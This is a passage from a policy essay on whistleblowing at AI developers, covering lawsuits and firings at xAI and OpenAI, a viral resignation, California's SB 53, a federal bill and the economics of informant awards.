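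The employees had to present their worries as a securities matter. They argued in part that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company had made no such commitments, its employees would have had nothing to report.

### An engineer's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court, claiming that xAI had fired him the previous September for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Kim says Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. He says Ba fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) gives only Kim's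 side, because neither company immediately responded to questions.

Kim complained to people inside xAI, and the article mentions no report to a regulator. He asked a court to compensate him for losing his job, which it could do without deciding whether Grok is dangerous. The case might still uncover safety records, since Kim can demand evidence about what he told his managers.

Kim claims in his lawsuit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". He probably included that claim because California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of law. The statute fits a report that a company has broken the law better than a prediction that it will. SB 53, California's AI safety law, might have suited his complaint better, but it took effect more than three months after he says he lost his job.

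### A resignation that reached Congress

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, after four months at Anthropic, he resigned with a post on X, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that he gave up his equity. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

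Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

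None of this coverage mentions a complaint to a regulator, but the speaker of the New York City Council later asked Coxon to testify at an October hearing alongside representatives of AI companies (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of the post. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of planning a broad AI law. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions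 usually undermine their own credibility.

The Senate didn't pass anything quickly either. A week after the post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). On September 29, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

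Coxon's warning got far more attention than a tip to a regulator would have. But none of these steps was an investigation of a developer, perhaps partly because the warning was about the whole industry. "AI could kill us all" gives an investigator no specific record to ask for, unlike a claim such as "This company skipped its biological weapons test in June."

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

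Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research group that OpenAI had invited to examine it. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no specific reasons and didn't connect the firings to METR.

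The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni had been working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that she had received access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to a news site that had written about OpenAI's Astra model.

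Both accounts could be partly true. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on, so a manager might have seen a violation where Korbak thought he had permission. Outsiders would need to read the policies and the messages to judge. OpenAI's vagueness also means the remaining staff can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, points out that OpenAI's president had just signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with an outside evaluator.

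The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety oversight bodies and published it on October 8. Neither those bodies nor METR is a public authority. The three researchers have not announced a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. This may affect their legal protection, because whistleblower laws usually protect people only if they report to particular recipients.

### Whom California's law protects

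SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors, or an engineer in another department who sees a worrying result.

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing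 evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

The second ground covers some dangers that break no law, but only those that reach SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic harm. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that the harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft with similar limits, gives the example of a model that provides extremely good help with conventional explosives. An employee who reported the model would probably not have been protected, however many people it could help kill, because conventional explosives weren't on the list.

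Everyone else has to rely mainly on California's general statute, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or inside the company. SB 53 helps these employees indirectly by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a software engineer who reports that her company broke its framework is reporting a violation of law. If the framework doesn't cover the danger she reports, she may have no protection. New York and Illinois have broader laws, which protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

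Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer worried about a danger that breaks no law might have to leave out the technical details that would make officials take her seriously.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They could report to Congress, the Justice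 Department, a regulator or their own employer. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains, but the bill offers no award for the information itself.

The Senate referred the bill to its health and labor committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither had become law by August, according to Sayidali and colleagues. If Congress doesn't pass the original bill before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

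Congress could also weaken California's existing protections for AI company employees. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override included SB 53's employee protections and Congress passed no equivalent, safety staff in California would be less protected than they are now.

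### What a share of the penalty would be worth

If California copied the SEC and paid informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collected, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The award would therefore replace between two and six and a half months' pay, and would cover at most 15 percent of what Kokotajlo risked. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, an informant who reported a single violation would receive nothing.

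The EU is at the other extreme. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion. The same shares would come to between $150 million and $450 million, though the EU pays no such awards. The last column of the table shows how likely the largest award would have to be to make up, on average, for a $2 million loss:

| Penalty | 10% award | 30% award | Chance needed to offset $2 million |
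|---|---|---|---|
| One California violation, $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | Not enough even if certain |
| Twelve California violations, $12 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | 56% |
| EU maximum, $1.5 billion | $150 million | $450 million | 0.4% |

The California award is too small to persuade many insiders to report, and the European one seems far too large. An informant with a 1 percent chance of winning the EU award would have an expected payout of at least $1.5 million, so sending in even quite weak evidence would make financial sense, and officials would have to screen it. An award capped at perhaps $10 million would still cover most informants' losses.

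Another problem with percentage-based rewards is that an informant at a rich company would earn much more than one at a small company that had hidden the same danger.

Percentage awards make more sense for AI wrongdoing that is clearly illegal and easy to put a price on. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report illegal AI chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction. If a company smuggled $50 million of chips, the fine could be $100 million and the award between $10 million and $30 million. A shipping clerk could provide most of the evidence by photographing the labels on the boxes, and officials could check it by tracing the serial numbers.

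AI insiders can already earn SEC awards for reporting that their company lied to investors about safety. As more AI developers sell shares to the public, they will make more statements that insiders could challenge. But *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current leadership as of March. Because the agency brings so few of these cases, an employee can't expect an award.

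### Paying for dangers that bring no penalty

A legislature could avoid tying rewards to penalties by offering a fixed sum. For example, it could pay $3 million to the first person who gives a regulator evidence of a hidden catastrophic danger, if the regulator confirms it. The award wouldn't depend on the developer's revenue or on whether anyone had broken a law. Five awards a year would cost $15 million, which a small levy on frontier developers could cover.

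Deciding what counts as confirmation is the difficult part. With a percentage award, a court ruling or settlement has already established that something was wrong. Without a ruling or settlement, officials would have to decide, and an agency that had overlooked the danger might be reluctant to admit that the informant was right. Independent experts could decide instead and give written reasons.

Many of the people likely to win rewards would be those whose job is to find dangers. A tester who discovered that a model could help design a pathogen might earn $3 million by telling the state the next day, before her colleagues had a chance to fix the problem. One solution would be to pay only if managers knew about the danger and did nothing for, say, 30 days, with an exception for emergencies. She could still warn the state at once without losing her claim.

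Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Someone who wanted a frightening result could remove a model's safeguards, ask it the same question 10,000 times and report only the worst answer. The regulator would need staff who could repeat the test under realistic conditions before it paid a reward.

### Small teams and dangerous details

Anonymity is weaker at AI companies than at a large bank or hospital, because only a few people may know about a particular result. If six people saw a test report and the regulator asked for it by name a week later, the company would have six suspects. A regulator could make the source harder to identify by asking every developer for the same type of report, or by waiting for a routine inspection if the danger weren't urgent.

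Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that rumors connected them to a leak they had nothing to do with. An award would compensate the real informant for some of this risk, but it would not help a colleague whom the company blamed by mistake. Ganz and Koch suggest protecting people whom an employer merely believes to be whistleblowers, which would help such colleagues with little downside.

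Awards encourage informants to collect as much proof as possible, and some of that proof may itself be dangerous. An engineer who copied a model's instructions for making a virus more contagious onto her own laptop would give thieves another place to steal them from. LawAI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring away their staff.

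A reward program should pay only for confidential reports to a designated office with secure systems. Informants could tell the office where the records are instead of bringing them, and the office could then demand them from the company. Wilson and colleagues argue that an informant can often report a finding of serious risk without revealing trade secrets. For example, an informant could report that "the June test found that the model could guide a novice through the work." A regulator would then know what to request, and the report wouldn't help an attacker much.

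### What awards could do to trust inside companies

According to ABC News, OpenAI defended the three firings by saying its work requires a great deal of trust. Safety work does require trust, because researchers need to write frankly about their failures. They might write less if any colleague could collect $3 million by reporting a careless note, and investigators would then have fewer records to find. Firing people without a clear explanation can have the same effect, as the three researchers argue in their letter.

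An award's design affects whether employees warn their managers first. Debevoise points out that the Justice Department's award program pays only for misconduct that the government didn't already know about, so an employee might go straight to prosecutors in case her company reports it before she does. The program tries to counter this by giving companies up to 120 days after an internal complaint to report themselves and earn lenient treatment, even if the employee has already contacted prosecutors. An AI program could also protect employees who report internally first, by treating the date of the internal report as the date of the tip.

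### The case for protection without payment

Insiders may stay quiet mainly for reasons other than money. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee didn't know of any government channel for reporting concerns and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Another expected to face subtle consequences rather than be fired. A clear notice of employees' rights and a ban on contracts that forbid reporting would help the first employee more than a reward would.

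Ganz and Koch, whose organizations work on AI whistleblowing, recommend protections rather than awards. They want courts to restore lost equity, and they want workers to be allowed to stay in the country if retaliation would otherwise end their visa. They would presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, and set fines for retaliation in proportion to the company's revenue, ideally paid to the employee. A rule protecting vested equity would have removed the threat to Kokotajlo's $2 million without the state paying anyone. Protections are also less likely than awards to attract baseless tips, since nobody can profit from a tip alone.

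Protection still depends on proving retaliation, and employers often have another explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that hardly anyone could prove the firing was retaliation. The process can also take years. Wilson and colleagues describe a federal investigation of a Boeing whistleblower's retaliation complaint that lasted nearly four years. A law against retaliatory firing also does little for someone like Coxon, who quit, or for a researcher whom the few other frontier developers quietly decline to hire.

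Coxon and Kokotajlo spoke out with no prospect of an award, so some insiders don't need one. Nobody knows how many others stayed silent because of what they would lose. A legislature could try to reach those people by covering an informant's documented losses, up to a limit, once a regulator had confirmed the danger. An engineer who earned $557,000 a year and couldn't find similar work for two years would receive about $1.1 million, while a colleague who reported the same danger and kept her job would receive nothing. Compensation for losses would give people much less reason to exaggerate than a prize would, but an honest informant would still go unpaid if the regulator wrongly dismissed her report.
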